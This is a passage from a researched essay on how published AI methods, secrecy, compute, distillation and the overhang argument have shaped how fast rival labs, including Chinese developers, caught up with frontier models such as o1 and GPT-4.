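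The charts gave rivals a reason to spend money on this kind of training, much as GPT-3 had given them a reason to spend it on larger models. DeepSeek, a Chinese company, released a preview of its own reasoning model on 20 November 2024, 69 days after OpenAI's o1 preview. OpenAI released the full o1 on 5 December. DeepSeek released R1 on 20 January 2025, 130 days after the o1 preview, along with the model's weights and a paper on its training.

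DeepSeek began with an experiment called R1-Zero. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) explains that DeepSeek applied reinforcement learning directly to a pre-trained model, without first showing it any human-written reasoning. The rewards came from fixed rules. A program checked whether maths answers were correct, whether code ran properly, and whether the model had put its reasoning in the right place.

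DeepSeek's algorithm generates a group of answers to each question and scores each one against the group:

A = (reward − group average) / standard deviation of the group

If 4 of 16 answers are correct and earn a reward of 1, while the rest earn 0, the average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Subtracting the average from each reward and dividing by the standard deviation gives each correct answer a score of about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. Training then makes the correct answers more likely and the wrong ones less likely. Over the training run, R1-Zero's accuracy on the 2024 AIME rose from 15.6 per cent to more than 70 per cent.

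Its reasoning was hard to read and mixed English with Chinese. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes how the company fixed this in four stages:

1. Fine-tune the pre-trained model on a few thousand examples of readable reasoning.
2. Apply reinforcement learning to reasoning problems, with an added reward for keeping to one language.
3. Have the resulting model produce many answers, keep the best, and fine-tune on about 800,000 examples that also cover other kinds of writing.
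4. Apply reinforcement learning again to a wider range of requests, using reward models trained on preferences as well as fixed rules.

DeepSeek also reported two methods that had little success at large scale: rewarding individual steps of the reasoning, and searching through possible solutions as a chess program searches through moves. Without that report, a rival starting from OpenAI's charts might have spent months on either method.

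### Whether DeepSeek found the method itself

Mark Chen, who led research at OpenAI, wrote in January 2025 that DeepSeek had independently found some of the core ideas behind o1. His claim is more credible because he had little reason to flatter a competitor and because DeepSeek had published its reinforcement-learning algorithm in February 2024, seven months before the o1 preview. But OpenAI also said in January 2025 that it had evidence DeepSeek had used outputs from OpenAI's models for training. DeepSeek's work was independent at most in the sense that it worked out the method without seeing OpenAI's, since it already knew from o1 that such a method existed.

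The other Chinese paper of that month, *Kimi k1.5: Scaling Reinforcement Learning with LLMs*, makes the method look easier to find. Moonshot AI, a start-up in Beijing, announced its model on the same day as R1 and reported results that matched o1 on several tests. Moonshot also used reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, without step-by-step rewards or search. Two companies with different models reached similar recipes about four months after seeing the same charts.

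If DeepSeek had kept its method secret, researchers could have learned much of it from Moonshot. DeepSeek's secrecy alone would therefore hardly have delayed the spread of the basic recipe, although only DeepSeek released its model's weights. The delay would have been longer if both companies had kept their methods secret, as OpenAI had. Publication also let outsiders study questions that OpenAI's charts had left open. For example, *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2025) studies how reinforcement learning scales in maths and draws on Kimi k1.5 among many other papers.

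### How much depended on the 2022 paper

Without the paper by Wei and colleagues, another group would probably have published the technique within about six months. The scratchpad paper had already used worked steps in a prompt, and GSM8K was available as a test for them. Google was also about to announce PaLM and wanted to show that the model could reason. Since the technique was worth about ten months of progress on multi-step maths, the paper could have brought such abilities forward by up to the full six months. It would not have brought forward abilities that gain nothing from written steps.

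The chain-of-thought paper probably had a much smaller effect on o1, bringing it forward by perhaps a few weeks. A six-month delay in 2022 would have set o1 back by six months in 2024 only if OpenAI had been waiting for research that built on the paper. OpenAI had known the basic idea since before GPT-3 and had the staff to develop it. Jason Wei joined OpenAI in 2023 and worked on o1, so he could have brought what he knew even if Google had never let him publish it.

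R1-Zero depended even less on the prompt, because it learned to reason at length without worked examples. By then, though, the internet contained many step-by-step answers written by other models, and DeepSeek's pre-training text probably included some of them. The main thing DeepSeek and Moonshot learned from OpenAI, through a product announcement, was that reinforcement learning on long chains of thought would be worth the effort.

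Any speed-up may also have done less harm than the same gain from a larger model. Christiano considers AI unusually safe when it works through steps people can read, because they can check what it is doing. That benefit is limited because, as the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell told Quanta, the written reasoning may not reflect what happens inside the model. It may also be temporary. According to a news report relayed in Slashdot's *OpenAI's New Reasoning Technique Alarms AI Safety Experts* (2026), OpenAI's Astra model uses recurrent depth, a technique that lets it do some of its reasoning outside the usual written sequence.

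## How fast rivals catch up when methods are withheld

Since 2023 the leading American companies have said much less about how they train their best models, but rivals surpassed GPT-4 in about a year, and the best open-weight models, which anyone can download, now trail the frontier by roughly four to ten months. This counts against the idea that secrecy gives a company a long lead. If papers were the main thing keeping rivals close, the leader should have pulled away once it stopped publishing its methods. This is not a clean test, however, because far more money and many more competitors entered the field over the same years.

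### What the companies stopped publishing

The *GPT-4 Technical Report*, which OpenAI released with the model in March 2023, says that GPT-4 is a transformer, that its training data included public and licensed material, and that it was fine-tuned with RLHF. OpenAI withheld the model's size, hardware, training compute, dataset make-up and training method, citing competition and the safety implications of such large models.

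But OpenAI did publish evidence that scaling was still predictable. Shortly after the training run began, it forecast GPT-4's final loss very accurately by fitting a scaling law, L(C) = aC^b + c, to models that had used at most a ten-thousandth of the compute. It also used models with at most a thousandth of the compute to predict GPT-4's pass rate on most of a set of programming problems. The main miss was on the easiest group, where GPT-4 did worse than predicted. The charts gave compute only as a fraction of GPT-4's own, so rivals could not work out how much they would need. OpenAI had withheld its methods but confirmed that a much larger model was worth building, and in GPT-3's case that news had probably helped Google and DeepMind more than any technical detail.

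Google changed its policy at about the same time. That February, Jeff Dean had announced limits that let researchers release a paper only after Google had a chance to use the findings in products, according to the *Washington Post* report summarized in Fox Business' *Google, OpenAI to restrict public AI research releases as competition heats up*.

In April 2025 the *Financial Times*, citing seven current and former scientists, reported that DeepMind had tightened its vetting of papers (The Next Web, *DeepMind’s new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO*, 2025). "Strategic" papers on generative AI now had to wait six months before publication. One researcher said they could not imagine DeepMind releasing the transformer papers now (extract in Slashdot, *DeepMind is Holding Back Release of AI Research*, 2025). DeepMind responded that it still published hundreds of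 papers a year (Joshua Berkowitz, *Shifting Tides*).

Some of the withheld work would have been of little use to a rival. Sherwood News' *Google’s DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage* reports that, according to researchers, DeepMind held back results that made Google's models look weak and results that exposed weaknesses in OpenAI's. Google also became slower to publish safety information. It released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 without a model card, which describes how a company built and tested a model, and published a six-page card three weeks later, according to Fortune's *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of breach of trust* (2025).

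By 2026 outsiders had little information about how the leading closed models were trained. Epoch AI's model database has no training compute figure for GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 or Gemini 3.1 Pro, three of that year's leading closed models. DeepSeek, Moonshot and others kept publishing methods and weights, so companies that withheld their own research could still read much of what others published.

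### How long rivals took to match GPT-4

*Is the gap between open and closed models growing?* compares models on WeirdML, a test of unusual machine-learning programming tasks. Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus, released in March 2024, twelve months after OpenAI's GPT-4, was a significant advance over it. The first open-weight model to match GPT-4 was Meta's largest Llama 3 model, released in July 2024, sixteen months after GPT-4.

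Rivals had taken longer, fifteen months, to release a model that matched GPT-3, although OpenAI had published far more about it. But that figure partly reflects how eager companies were to release their models, since DeepMind had kept a better one, Gopher, unreleased for a year. Companies became much more eager after ChatGPT. Secrecy may still have slowed rivals, but the comparison shows that any such effect was smaller than the effect of everything else that had changed.

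OpenAI's o1 is a more direct test, since its training method was secret, and DeepSeek followed it with R1 in about four months.

### Measuring the lag of open-weight models

Epoch AI measures how far open-weight models lag behind the best models of any kind, using an index that combines many benchmarks into a single score. For each day in a period, its analysts take the best open-weight model released by then and find the most recent date on which the best model of any kind was not significantly better. The lag is the time since that date, which they average over the period. Epoch AI found a lag of three months for January 2023 to October 2025 and four months for January to May 2026. The later gap was 8 points on the index, with a 90 per cent interval of 7 to 11.

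Epoch's estimate of the lag is shorter because it counts an open model as behind only when its score is significantly lower. Moonshot's open-weight Kimi K2.6, released on 20 April 2026, scored 151.6, while Google's Gemini 3 Pro had scored 153.5 the previous November. On a strict comparison, Kimi K2.6 was at least five months behind. But both scores are uncertain by several points, so Epoch's analysts resample the benchmark results many times and recalculate both. They count the open model as having caught up if it comes out ahead in at least 5 per cent of the samples. When they require a strictly higher score instead, the average lag for 2026 rises from four months to six.

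Epoch AI warns that even this estimate may be too short. Open-weight models tend to do worse on private tests, perhaps because their developers tune them to public ones, and companies with closed models do not always release their best ones. *How far behind are open models?* measures the time between the first closed model and the first open model to pass a given score on each of 17 benchmarks, some public and some private. The gap was four to six months on public benchmarks and eight to ten on private ones. It had been smallest in January 2025, when DeepSeek released R1, and had grown since.

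The private-test figure has its own biases. Testers often run open models through outside hosting companies to keep the questions secret, and a faulty setup can lower those models' scores. OpenAI had access to some of the problems in one of the private tests, which may have made the best closed models look better than they were. On cyber tasks, AISI, the UK government's AI Security Institute, put the lag at four to seven months in mid-2026, down from six to ten months. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives a lag of six to seven months.

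Benchmarks also leave out some of what customers pay for. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) claims that nobody used R1 for economically valuable work, and that open models became capable of many of the programming tasks behind Anthropic's revenue only in the summer of 2026. By that standard, R1, the most famous case of fast catching up, seems to have closed much less of the gap than its benchmark scores suggested.

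### Catching up without a paper

A follower has several ways to learn from a leader that publishes nothing. In Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), Anson Ho lists gossip between researchers, staff who change employers, and reconstruction from public information. He also describes a "four-minute mile" effect, in which seeing that something is possible encourages others to try it, as GPT-3 and o1 did for rivals. Despite limited public information, a small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, within seven months of its release.

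DeepMind evidently worries that departing staff will take its methods to rivals. It has made some of them wait before joining a competitor, and has put certain senior researchers on paid leave for up to a year, according to TechRepublic's *Some AI Talent 'In Despair' Reportedly About Google DeepMind's Noncompete Rules* (2025). A year is longer than most estimates of how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones, so much of what a researcher knows may be out of date by the time they start work elsewhere.

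The follower can also train on the leader's outputs, which the industry loosely calls distillation. Anthropic has accused the Chinese developers DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of doing this with Claude. Fast Company Middle East reports that Google has complained of someone who prompted Gemini more than 100,000 times to find out how it works. In Ho's examples, a 32-billion-parameter model trained on R1's outputs scored 72.6 per cent on the AIME maths exam, close to R1's own 79.8, but a 1.5-billion-parameter one scored only 28.9. He guesses, with low confidence, that distillation makes a follower's compute go several times further over a broad range of tasks.

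Withholding a paper doesn't prevent any of this. A company can make distillation harder by restricting who may use its model, and can slow staff moves with contracts, but selling a product reveals that it works. Some rivals will also discover the method themselves, as DeepSeek seems to have done with parts of o1's.

Comparing compute gives a rough check on how much these routes achieve together. In 2025 Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute as MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined. If effective compute grows 15-fold a year, a developer with a tenth of the compute and equally good methods should trail by ln 10 / ln 15 years, or about ten months. If open developers trail by only four months, they are making up more than half of that delay, through distillation or other means. If they trail by eight to ten months, as on the private tests, they are making up little or none of it. In either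 case, the difference in compute is enough to explain the whole lag, without any secret methods.

### How much of a lead comes from private methods

Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, tried to measure the private part directly. They collected 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025, with their scores on MMLU-Pro, a broad multiple-choice exam. They then fitted this equation:

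ln(y / (1 − y)) = β₀ + β log₁₀ C + δ + ν + ε

Here y is a model's score after a correction for guessing, and C is its training compute. Models released in the same period share the term δ, models from the same developer share ν, and ε is the remainder. The estimate of β was 0.789, so ten times the compute would raise a model's score from 30 per cent to about 49 per cent. Any other term can be converted to a compute multiplier by dividing it by β and raising 10 to that power. For the last of the three periods δ was 0.692, so the multiplier is 10^(0.692/0.789), or 7.5. By this estimate, progress shared across the field between early 2023 and late 2024 was worth 7.5 times as much compute.

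Developers differed far more than that in compute efficiency. Nvidia and Microsoft got about 60 times as much out of their compute as small developers did, and DeepSeek got 2.3 times as much. Among models from the same company, efficiency differed 41-fold between the 90th and 10th percentiles.

The contributions look very different at the frontier and among small models. This table gives the change in ln(y / (1 − y)) between two pairs of models:

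| Source of change | Best model: Llama 2 70B to GPT-4.5 | Smallest model to score 15 per cent: Flan-UL2 to Minitron 4B |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute | +2.9 | −1.4 |
| Shared progress | +0.7 | +0.7 |
| Developer's own methods | +0.3 | +0.8 |
| The particular model | −1.3 | 0.0 |
| Total | +2.5 | +0.1 |

The score at the frontier rose from 30 to 85 per cent, and extra compute alone would account for an even larger rise. Among small models, Nvidia's Minitron slightly beat Google's Flan-UL2 with a fiftieth of the compute, and shared and private methods contributed about equally. Mertens and colleagues conclude that a developer's own techniques matter mainly for making cheaper models, and that nobody is likely to hold the lead without better access to compute.

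The frontier result relies on outsiders' guesses about how much compute closed companies used. The study puts GPT-4.5 at about 4 × 10²⁷ operations, eight times Epoch AI's speculative figure for Grok 4, a later model that xAI trained at an unusually large scale. If the GPT-4.5 figure is too high, the regression attributes too much to compute and underestimates GPT-4.5's efficiency to compensate, which would explain the −1.3. Compute was still the largest factor when Mertens and colleagues left out the models with guessed figures. But a regression like this also attributes to compute the gains from any method whose benefits appear only at scale, and Gundlach and colleagues found that the transformer is such a method.

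The 7.5-fold figure is not robust either. The estimate for the middle period, which ended in June 2024, was already 7.8, so the study found no shared progress after that. Among the major developers alone, the coefficients imply a gain of about 2.2-fold, which is not statistically distinguishable from no gain.

"Developer-specific" advantages include better data, engineering skill and the use of a larger model as a teacher, none of which has to be secret. The compute formula also leaves out the compute used to train the teacher. Nvidia and Microsoft, the two most efficient developers, have released the weights of many of their small models. OpenAI's coefficient implies a tenfold advantage over small developers, but the uncertainty is so wide that the data are also compatible with no advantage. The study excludes reasoning models, for which private training methods may matter more.

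### What secrecy has bought

Even a follower that learned everything on the day of a release would have to train its own model, which Ho estimates takes about three months. If the lag is four months, as Epoch estimates, secrecy could explain roughly one month of it. The private tests imply a longer lag, which leaves five to seven months after training, and the shortage of chips must account for some of that.

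This calculation counts from release, but a company may use a new method internally for many months before selling anything built with it. If it had published on discovery, as Google did with the transformer, rivals could have started that much sooner. Most of the time leaders have gained from secrecy probably comes from this period before release, and outsiders can't measure it. DeepMind's six-month embargo is consistent with this view, since it covers the period when a new method is most likely to be unknown elsewhere.

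Secrecy has not kept any one company in the lead. Google had limited its publications for more than two years when Gemini 3 outperformed every rival in late 2025, but by August 2026 its models were no longer competitive with the best American ones, according to Fortune's *How stalled models, missed deadlines and staff burnout lead to the unraveling* (2026). The companies that overtook it were also secretive, so each company's secrecy may have offset the others'. Developers with fewer chips and no frontier model of their own to learn from may have lost more from this secrecy.

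The years before and after 2023 also differ less in openness than they seem to. OpenAI never released GPT-3's code or weights, and every paper published before 2023 is still available. Rivals trying to catch up with GPT-4 could draw on years of published research. They might have taken much longer if the leading companies had withheld the transformer and the scaling laws from the beginning.

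## Whether open Western papers narrowed China's gap

Chinese models have trailed the best American models by about seven months on average since 2023, although American companies have far more chips. Chinese developers learned much of what they needed to know about building large language models from Google, OpenAI and DeepMind papers. But American companies read the same papers, and the gap stayed narrow after the leading companies stopped publishing their methods. Since then, training on the outputs of American models has probably helped Chinese developers more than new Western papers have.

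### The Chinese models that followed GPT-3

Three Chinese models from 2021 and 2022 give an idea of how long it took to build something like GPT-3 from published research. The compute figures are based on six operations per parameter per token.

| Model | Developer | Made public | Parameters (billions) | Tokens (billions) | Training compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | OpenAI | May 2020 | 175 | 300 | 3.2 × 10²³ |
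| PanGu-α | Huawei | April 2021 | 200 | about 40 | 0.5 × 10²³ |
| Yuan 1.0 | Inspur, a server maker | September 2021 | 245 | 180 | 2.6 × 10²³ |
| GLM-130B | Tsinghua University and Zhipu AI | August 2022 | 130 | 400 | 3.1 × 10²³ |

Huawei passed GPT-3's size with PanGu-α within 11 months of GPT-3's publication, but it used so little text that training took less than a sixth of GPT-3's compute. Inspur came close to GPT-3's compute with Yuan 1.0 after 16 months. AI21 Labs in Israel had released Jurassic-1, which Cottier judged about as good as GPT-3, a month earlier, so two companies with access to the same papers took about equally long. PanGu-α and Yuan 1.0 were trained mainly on Chinese text, though, so their quality is hard to compare with GPT-3's.

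GLM-130B is easier to compare because about half of its training text was English. Its developers aimed to match GPT-3, and Rethink Priorities thought the model had probably surpassed it 26 months after OpenAI's paper. DeepMind and Google had both published better models by then.

### What the estimates of China's lag measure

Epoch AI compares Chinese and American models on the same capabilities index it uses for open-weight models. Since 2023, Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months, ranging from four to 14. For example, Alibaba's Qwen3-Max, from September 2025, scored 145.3, while OpenAI's o3, from April 2025, scored 146.8. Both scores are uncertain by several points.

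*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), compares models only on hacking skills. It bases its estimate of a four-to-seven-month lag on two Chinese models, Zhipu's GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek's V4-Pro. On 70 short tasks, GLM-5.2 matched American models released four months before it. On a simulated attack on a company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours, it got only as far as a model almost seven months older. AISI considers the simulated attacks weaker evidence because it has few of them, and warns against applying either result to other abilities.

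The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) used a broader set of tests. It found that GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, performed similarly overall to OpenAI's GPT-5.2, released in December 2025 (CAISI, 2026). CAISI had earlier estimated that DeepSeek's V4-Pro was about eight months behind, according to a summary by Signal and Syntax.

Estimates based on popularity make the gap look much smaller. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) uses scores from Arena, a website where people see answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. If one model's score is d points above another's, its expected share of the votes is

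p = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

In May 2023, GPT-4 had more than 1,300 points and the best Chinese model on the site had fewer than 1,000, Fortune (2026) reported. With a 300-point lead, GPT-4 would win about 85 per cent of the votes between the two. In February 2025, DeepSeek-R1 was only 5 points behind the American leader. By March 2026 the gap had grown to 39 points, at which the American model would win about 56 per cent of the votes.

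The 2023 comparison exaggerates the gap because the Chinese model, ChatGLM-6B, had only about 6 billion parameters. Stanford HAI also describes the 39 points as a lead of 2.7 per cent, a percentage with no clear meaning, since adding 1,000 points to every model's score would cut it to 1.6 per cent without changing any votes. Arena votes also don't show how many months China needs to catch up, and developers can tune their models to please the voters.

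Even the estimates in months measure only how long ago US models reached the level Chinese models have now. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the pseudonymous blogger scaling01 (2026) put Moonshot's Kimi K3, released in July 2026, 4.4 to 5.3 months behind on Epoch's index. But extending the Chinese trend forward, scaling01 expected China not to match Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview until 11 months after its April release. If the leader speeds up, a follower can need much longer than its measured lag to reach the leader's current level.

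Release dates also understate the American lead. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* adds roughly two months to the lead because Anthropic and OpenAI often use their best models internally for months before releasing them, while Chinese companies seem to release theirs quickly.

### What Chinese developers took from the papers

Chinese developers have been open about much of what they borrowed. In January 2024, DeepSeek published a study of scaling laws that started from a disagreement between OpenAI and DeepMind over how to divide a compute budget. DeepSeek used one of DeepMind's methods, which was to train models of about ten sizes at each of eight budgets between 10¹⁷ and 3 × 10²⁰ operations and find the size with the lowest loss at each budget.

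DeepSeek measured model size by M, the number of operations the model performs for each token, instead of by the number of parameters. Training compute is then C = M × D, where D is again the number of training tokens. On DeepSeek's own data, the best M grew as C^0.524 and the best D as C^0.476. With ten times the compute, a developer should therefore make the model about 3.3 times larger and use 3.0 times as much text, which is close to DeepMind's rule. An earlier, less carefully cleaned version of the data gave exponents of 0.450 and 0.550. DeepSeek concluded that better text justifies larger models, which might also explain part of the disagreement between OpenAI and DeepMind.

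If the eight budgets were evenly spaced on a logarithmic scale, all these runs together took about 4 × 10²¹ operations. DeepSeek then trained a model with 67 billion parameters on 2 trillion tokens, which took about 8 × 10²³ operations. The smaller runs took only about half a per cent as much computation, but DeepSeek knew which ones to do because of the earlier papers. It also took most of the model's internal design from Meta's LLaMA.

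Other companies did much the same. Alibaba based its first Qwen models on LLaMA's version of the transformer and trained the chat versions with supervised fine-tuning, a reward model and PPO, the three steps OpenAI had described for InstructGPT. The start-up 01.AI also used LLaMA's design, and drew criticism in November 2023 for renaming parts of it.

Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's founder, told the Chinese outlet 36Kr in 2023 that replicating existing models from public papers and open code was cheap. A year later he told the same outlet that the published designs were out of date. He thought LLaMA's was about two generations behind the best foreign practice in training efficiency and running costs. He also guessed that the best Chinese developers needed twice the compute of foreign ones because of weaker model design and training, and that less efficient use of data doubled this to four times.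 If effective compute grows 15-fold a year, that fourfold disadvantage equals about six months of progress. Liang was guessing at his rivals' private methods, but by his account the open literature gave Chinese developers a good start and left out much of what the leaders knew.

Other founders have looked for an advantage elsewhere. According to Interconnected, Kai-Fu Lee of 01.AI said in a 2024 podcast that his company's strengths were product managers with experience of China's mobile internet boom and engineers who would work long hours to cut running costs.

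### Chips, people and other companies' outputs

American companies have roughly 16 times as much AI computing power as Chinese companies, even counting the chips that Chinese companies rent abroad. According to ChinaTalk, the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, estimated that this difference alone should put China about 13 months behind. The conversion used for other gains in compute gives about 12 months (ln 16 / ln 15 years).

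The institute estimates that distillation, or training on a stronger model's outputs, closes about half of this gap, recovering 6.5 months and leaving 6.5, close to what Epoch AI measures. Saif Khan of the Centre for Technology & Statecraft also thinks the gap could almost double without distillation, according to Hindustan Times' *China increasingly depends on copying American AI*. The institute's figures explain the measured gap without any other factors. If Chinese companies also gain from cheap second-hand training data or their own inventions, either something else holds them back by about as much or distillation recovers less than 6.5 months.

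Distillation is widespread. Anthropic reported in September 2026 that five Chinese companies had collected more than 180 million messages from its models in five months. Epoch AI notes that a developer can distill R1 into a smaller model with around 4 billion tokens, and that MiniMax may have got 100 billion from Claude. But the usage counts come from Anthropic, which competes with these companies, and several Chinese companies deny that distillation explains their progress. Message counts are also weak evidence of how much a model improved.

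Western developers use distillation too. The Allen Institute for AI, an American non-profit, used it to build its open model Olmo 3 (CNAS, 2026). A published method can help both leaders and followers, but distillation helps followers much more because the leading companies have no better outside model to learn from.

China also has plenty of researchers who can read a paper and improve on it. More than half of the world's top AI researchers did their first degree in China, and more of them now stay to work there, according to 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips*. Some founders learned the methods while working with the people who invented them. Yang Zhilin, who started Moonshot, took his doctorate at Carnegie Mellon University and helped write two well-known papers on transformers with Google researchers. But Liang said that nobody who built DeepSeek's V2 model had come back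 from abroad. Foreign training helps, but papers and Chinese universities seem to be enough to produce a very good team.

Chinese companies also rely on American chips, which 80,000 Hours expects to provide about two-thirds of China's AI computing power by the end of 2027. Companies have bought some of these chips legally, smuggled others and rented many more in foreign data centres. According to CFR, the White House says Moonshot trained Kimi K3 on banned chips in Thailand.

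American companies and officials began restricting distillation and rented chips in 2026. Anthropic says its new defences have cut the data that distillers collect by 90 to 99 per cent, though it expects distillers to find ways around them. In November, Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat* reported that China's lag might grow to nine months, and that Zhipu had allegedly delayed releases because it had less access to advanced chips. Because both restrictions came at about the same time, it will be hard to separate their effects.

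### When papers would be the main cause

The 13-month estimate assumes that Chinese and American developers use equally good methods, so it already accounts for most of what Chinese developers learned from papers. With a sixteenth of the compute and no knowledge of the transformer, they would have been much more than 13 months behind.

Papers have helped Chinese developers more than distillation has if, without the papers, Chinese methods would now be more than seven to 15 months behind where they are. The threshold depends on how fast methods improve. Distillation is supposed to recover 6.5 months, which is equivalent to about four times the compute. If methods improve threefold a year, a developer needs about 15 months of research to find a fourfold improvement. At the tenfold rate that Anson Ho now thinks more likely, it needs about seven.

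Together, the open Western papers published since 2017 quite plausibly narrowed China's gap. Without any of them, a Chinese developer would have had to work out the transformer, scaling laws and RLHF itself, or learn about them from staff and products. Any single paper is much less likely to have narrowed the gap, because another group would usually have published something similar within a year or so.

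DeepSeek's R1 illustrates how much methods have mattered. It came out 22 months after GPT-4 and scored 139 on Epoch's index, compared with GPT-4's 126, though DeepSeek trained it with about 4 × 10²⁴ operations, a fifth of what GPT-4 took. More chips can't explain the higher score. Better data, DeepSeek's own inventions, distillation and published methods could all have contributed, but the scores don't show how much each did.

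Papers would also have to help Chinese developers more than American ones to narrow the gap. If a method makes everyone's compute three times as effective, a company with 16 times as much compute as its rival keeps the same relative advantage. A paper describing a leader's own discovery does help followers more, because the leader already knows the method. But OpenAI was a follower when it adopted Google's transformer, and it used the design to build the models that Chinese developers then had to match.

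The gap has also not grown as one would expect if China had depended on a steady supply of new Western papers. In late 2024, well after OpenAI and Google had become more secretive, Interconnected estimated that export controls were keeping China one to two years behind and predicted that the gap would widen by 2026. Most estimates for 2026 put the gap at four to eight months. This is only moderate evidence against such dependence, since Meta and the Chinese companies kept publishing and distillation grew over the same period.

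### Chinese methods in Western models

Western developers have used research from China since before GPT-3. Within each layer, the 2017 transformer adds each component's input to its output, which makes deep networks easier to train. Four researchers at Microsoft's laboratory in Beijing introduced this technique in 2015. In 2021 Su Jianlin and his colleagues at Zhuiyi, a company in Shenzhen, published rotary position embedding, which encodes a token's position in the text by rotating its query and key through an angle that depends on that position. Google used the method in PaLM and Meta used it in LLaMA, so Alibaba and DeepSeek were using a Chinese invention when they adopted LLaMA's design. Gundlach and colleagues measured a 1.44-fold saving in compute from a newer way of encoding token order, which suggests that such a method is worth about 1.6 months of progress at 15-fold growth a year.

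DeepSeek has since contributed more methods. Its multi-head latent attention (MLA) stores compressed keys and values, so the model needs less memory when it runs. GRPO, the reinforcement-learning algorithm DeepSeek used for R1, omits the extra network that PPO uses to estimate how well an answer will score. The French company Mistral used GRPO to train its Magistral reasoning models in 2025, and the Allen Institute for AI built on it for Olmo 3.

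These two adopters described their training openly. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google may use Chinese methods without saying so, so a list of known cases is bound to be incomplete. ChinaTalk nevertheless thinks American innovations far outnumber Chinese ones. Epoch AI notes that many of the most notable innovations, including modern transformer-based language models, scaling laws and reasoning models, came from Google and OpenAI. It doubts that companies with few chips will find new methods faster than companies with many.

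### Whether openness gave away a lead

On one reading of this history, American companies gave away an advantage that China would have needed years to acquire. Rethink Priorities made a cautious version of this case in 2022. It thought limiting the spread of important methods was worth some effort, and suggested that leading laboratories privately discuss the risks of disclosing them.

The other reading is that America's lead has always depended mainly on chips. Anthropic calls compute the most important ingredient of frontier models and credits export controls with protecting the American advantage. Anthropic competes with Chinese companies, so it benefits from those controls. Rethink Priorities, which has no such interest, also thought compute was a better target than methods, partly because governments can control chips more easily than ideas.

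The first reading fits the years before 2023 better. Chinese developers built their first large models on published research, and nothing else available to them could have replaced it quickly. But Google couldn't have published the transformer for American readers only. Keeping the design secret would have denied it to OpenAI as well as to Huawei and Alibaba, and the United States might have had a smaller lead to protect. The second reading fits the later years, when Chinese developers already knew the basic methods and chip shortages became a much larger part of what held them back. Liang's fourfold estimate suggests that unpublished knowledge was still worth several months in 2024, although some of that knowledge was probably experience and carefully prepared data, which companies rarely put in papers anyway.

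## The overhang argument for publishing early

A paper that speeds up AI leaves safety researchers less time, but they may regain some of it later. Paul Christiano argued in 2023 that early progress leaves less room for rapid progress later, when AI is more dangerous and each month matters more. If he is right, some of the papers from 2017 to 2022 may have done little harm even if they sped up progress at the frontier. Spending since 2020 partly supports his argument. The AI boom used up spare chips and money, but it also paid for chips that nobody would otherwise have made, and it took off after ChatGPT, long after most of the papers were published.

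### How an overhang builds up

Suppose the available chips and money would let the largest training run grow fourfold every year. If companies know that larger models work better, they use four times as much compute each year, and by year three they are training a model with 64 times the compute of the first. If nobody discovers this until year three, companies can make the whole 64-fold jump within months, because the chips and money are already there. They reach the same model at about the same date, but nobody has had a chance to study the intermediate models or write rules with them in mind. Researchers call the gap between what people could do and what they are doing an overhang. Publishing early lets companies close it in smaller steps.

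A hardware overhang is a supply of chips, or of factories that could make them, that nobody is using for AI. Before ChatGPT, manufacturers made close to 100 million graphics chips a year, mostly for video games, according to Second Thoughts' *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* (2026). An investment overhang is money that companies would spend on AI if they believed in it. According to S&P Global (2026), S&P 500 companies in 2021 held 3.3 times as much cash as they spent on buildings and equipment, three times the ratio at the peak of the dot-com boom. Existing models can also have unused capabilities. Jack Clark of Anthropic wrote in 2023 that neither OpenAI nor its partners knew the true extent of GPT-4's abilities when it came out (quoted by Simon Willison).

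Scaling laws help close the first two gaps because they give companies a reason to spend money and buy chips. RLHF and chain-of-thought prompting get more out of existing models.

Christiano defended RLHF partly by arguing that avoiding it would have created an overhang. In *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, he made a similar point about money, saying it would be significantly better if the training runs that transform society cost $10 billion rather than $1 billion. A field that spends $1 billion on one model may quickly increase that tenfold, but it will struggle to do the same from $10 billion.

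ChatGPT's sudden success fits this description, because most people had been underestimating language models. Christiano expected that GPT-4, released less than four months after ChatGPT, would have corrected this anyway.

### One day now for half a day later

Christiano put numbers on the trade in *Thoughts on sharing information about language model capabilities*. Speeding up AI by one day costs a day now. If this slows later progress enough to give back g days, and a later day is worth v times as much as a day now, the net gain, measured in present days, is

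g × v − 1

He guessed that g was 0.5, was sympathetic to estimates from 0 to 0.9, and thought v was probably about 2. With his central figures the gain is 0.5 × 2 − 1, or zero. The result changes quickly with either number:

| Days given back (g) | Later day worth the same (v = 1) | Worth twice as much (v = 2) | Worth four times as much (v = 4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| 0.25 | −0.75 | −0.5 | 0 |
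| 0.5 | −0.5 | 0 | +1 |
| 0.9 | −0.1 | +0.8 | +2.6 |

If no time is regained later, the trade is a loss however valuable later time is. If 0.9 days are regained, a later day only has to be worth about 11 per cent more than a day now. If half a day is regained and a later day is worth twice as much as a day now, the trade breaks even, but powerful AI still arrives half a day sooner. A paper that moved the frontier by 60 days would multiply every figure in the table by 60 without changing their signs. A paper whose results would have appeared soon anyway is therefore less important, but no more or less harmful per day.

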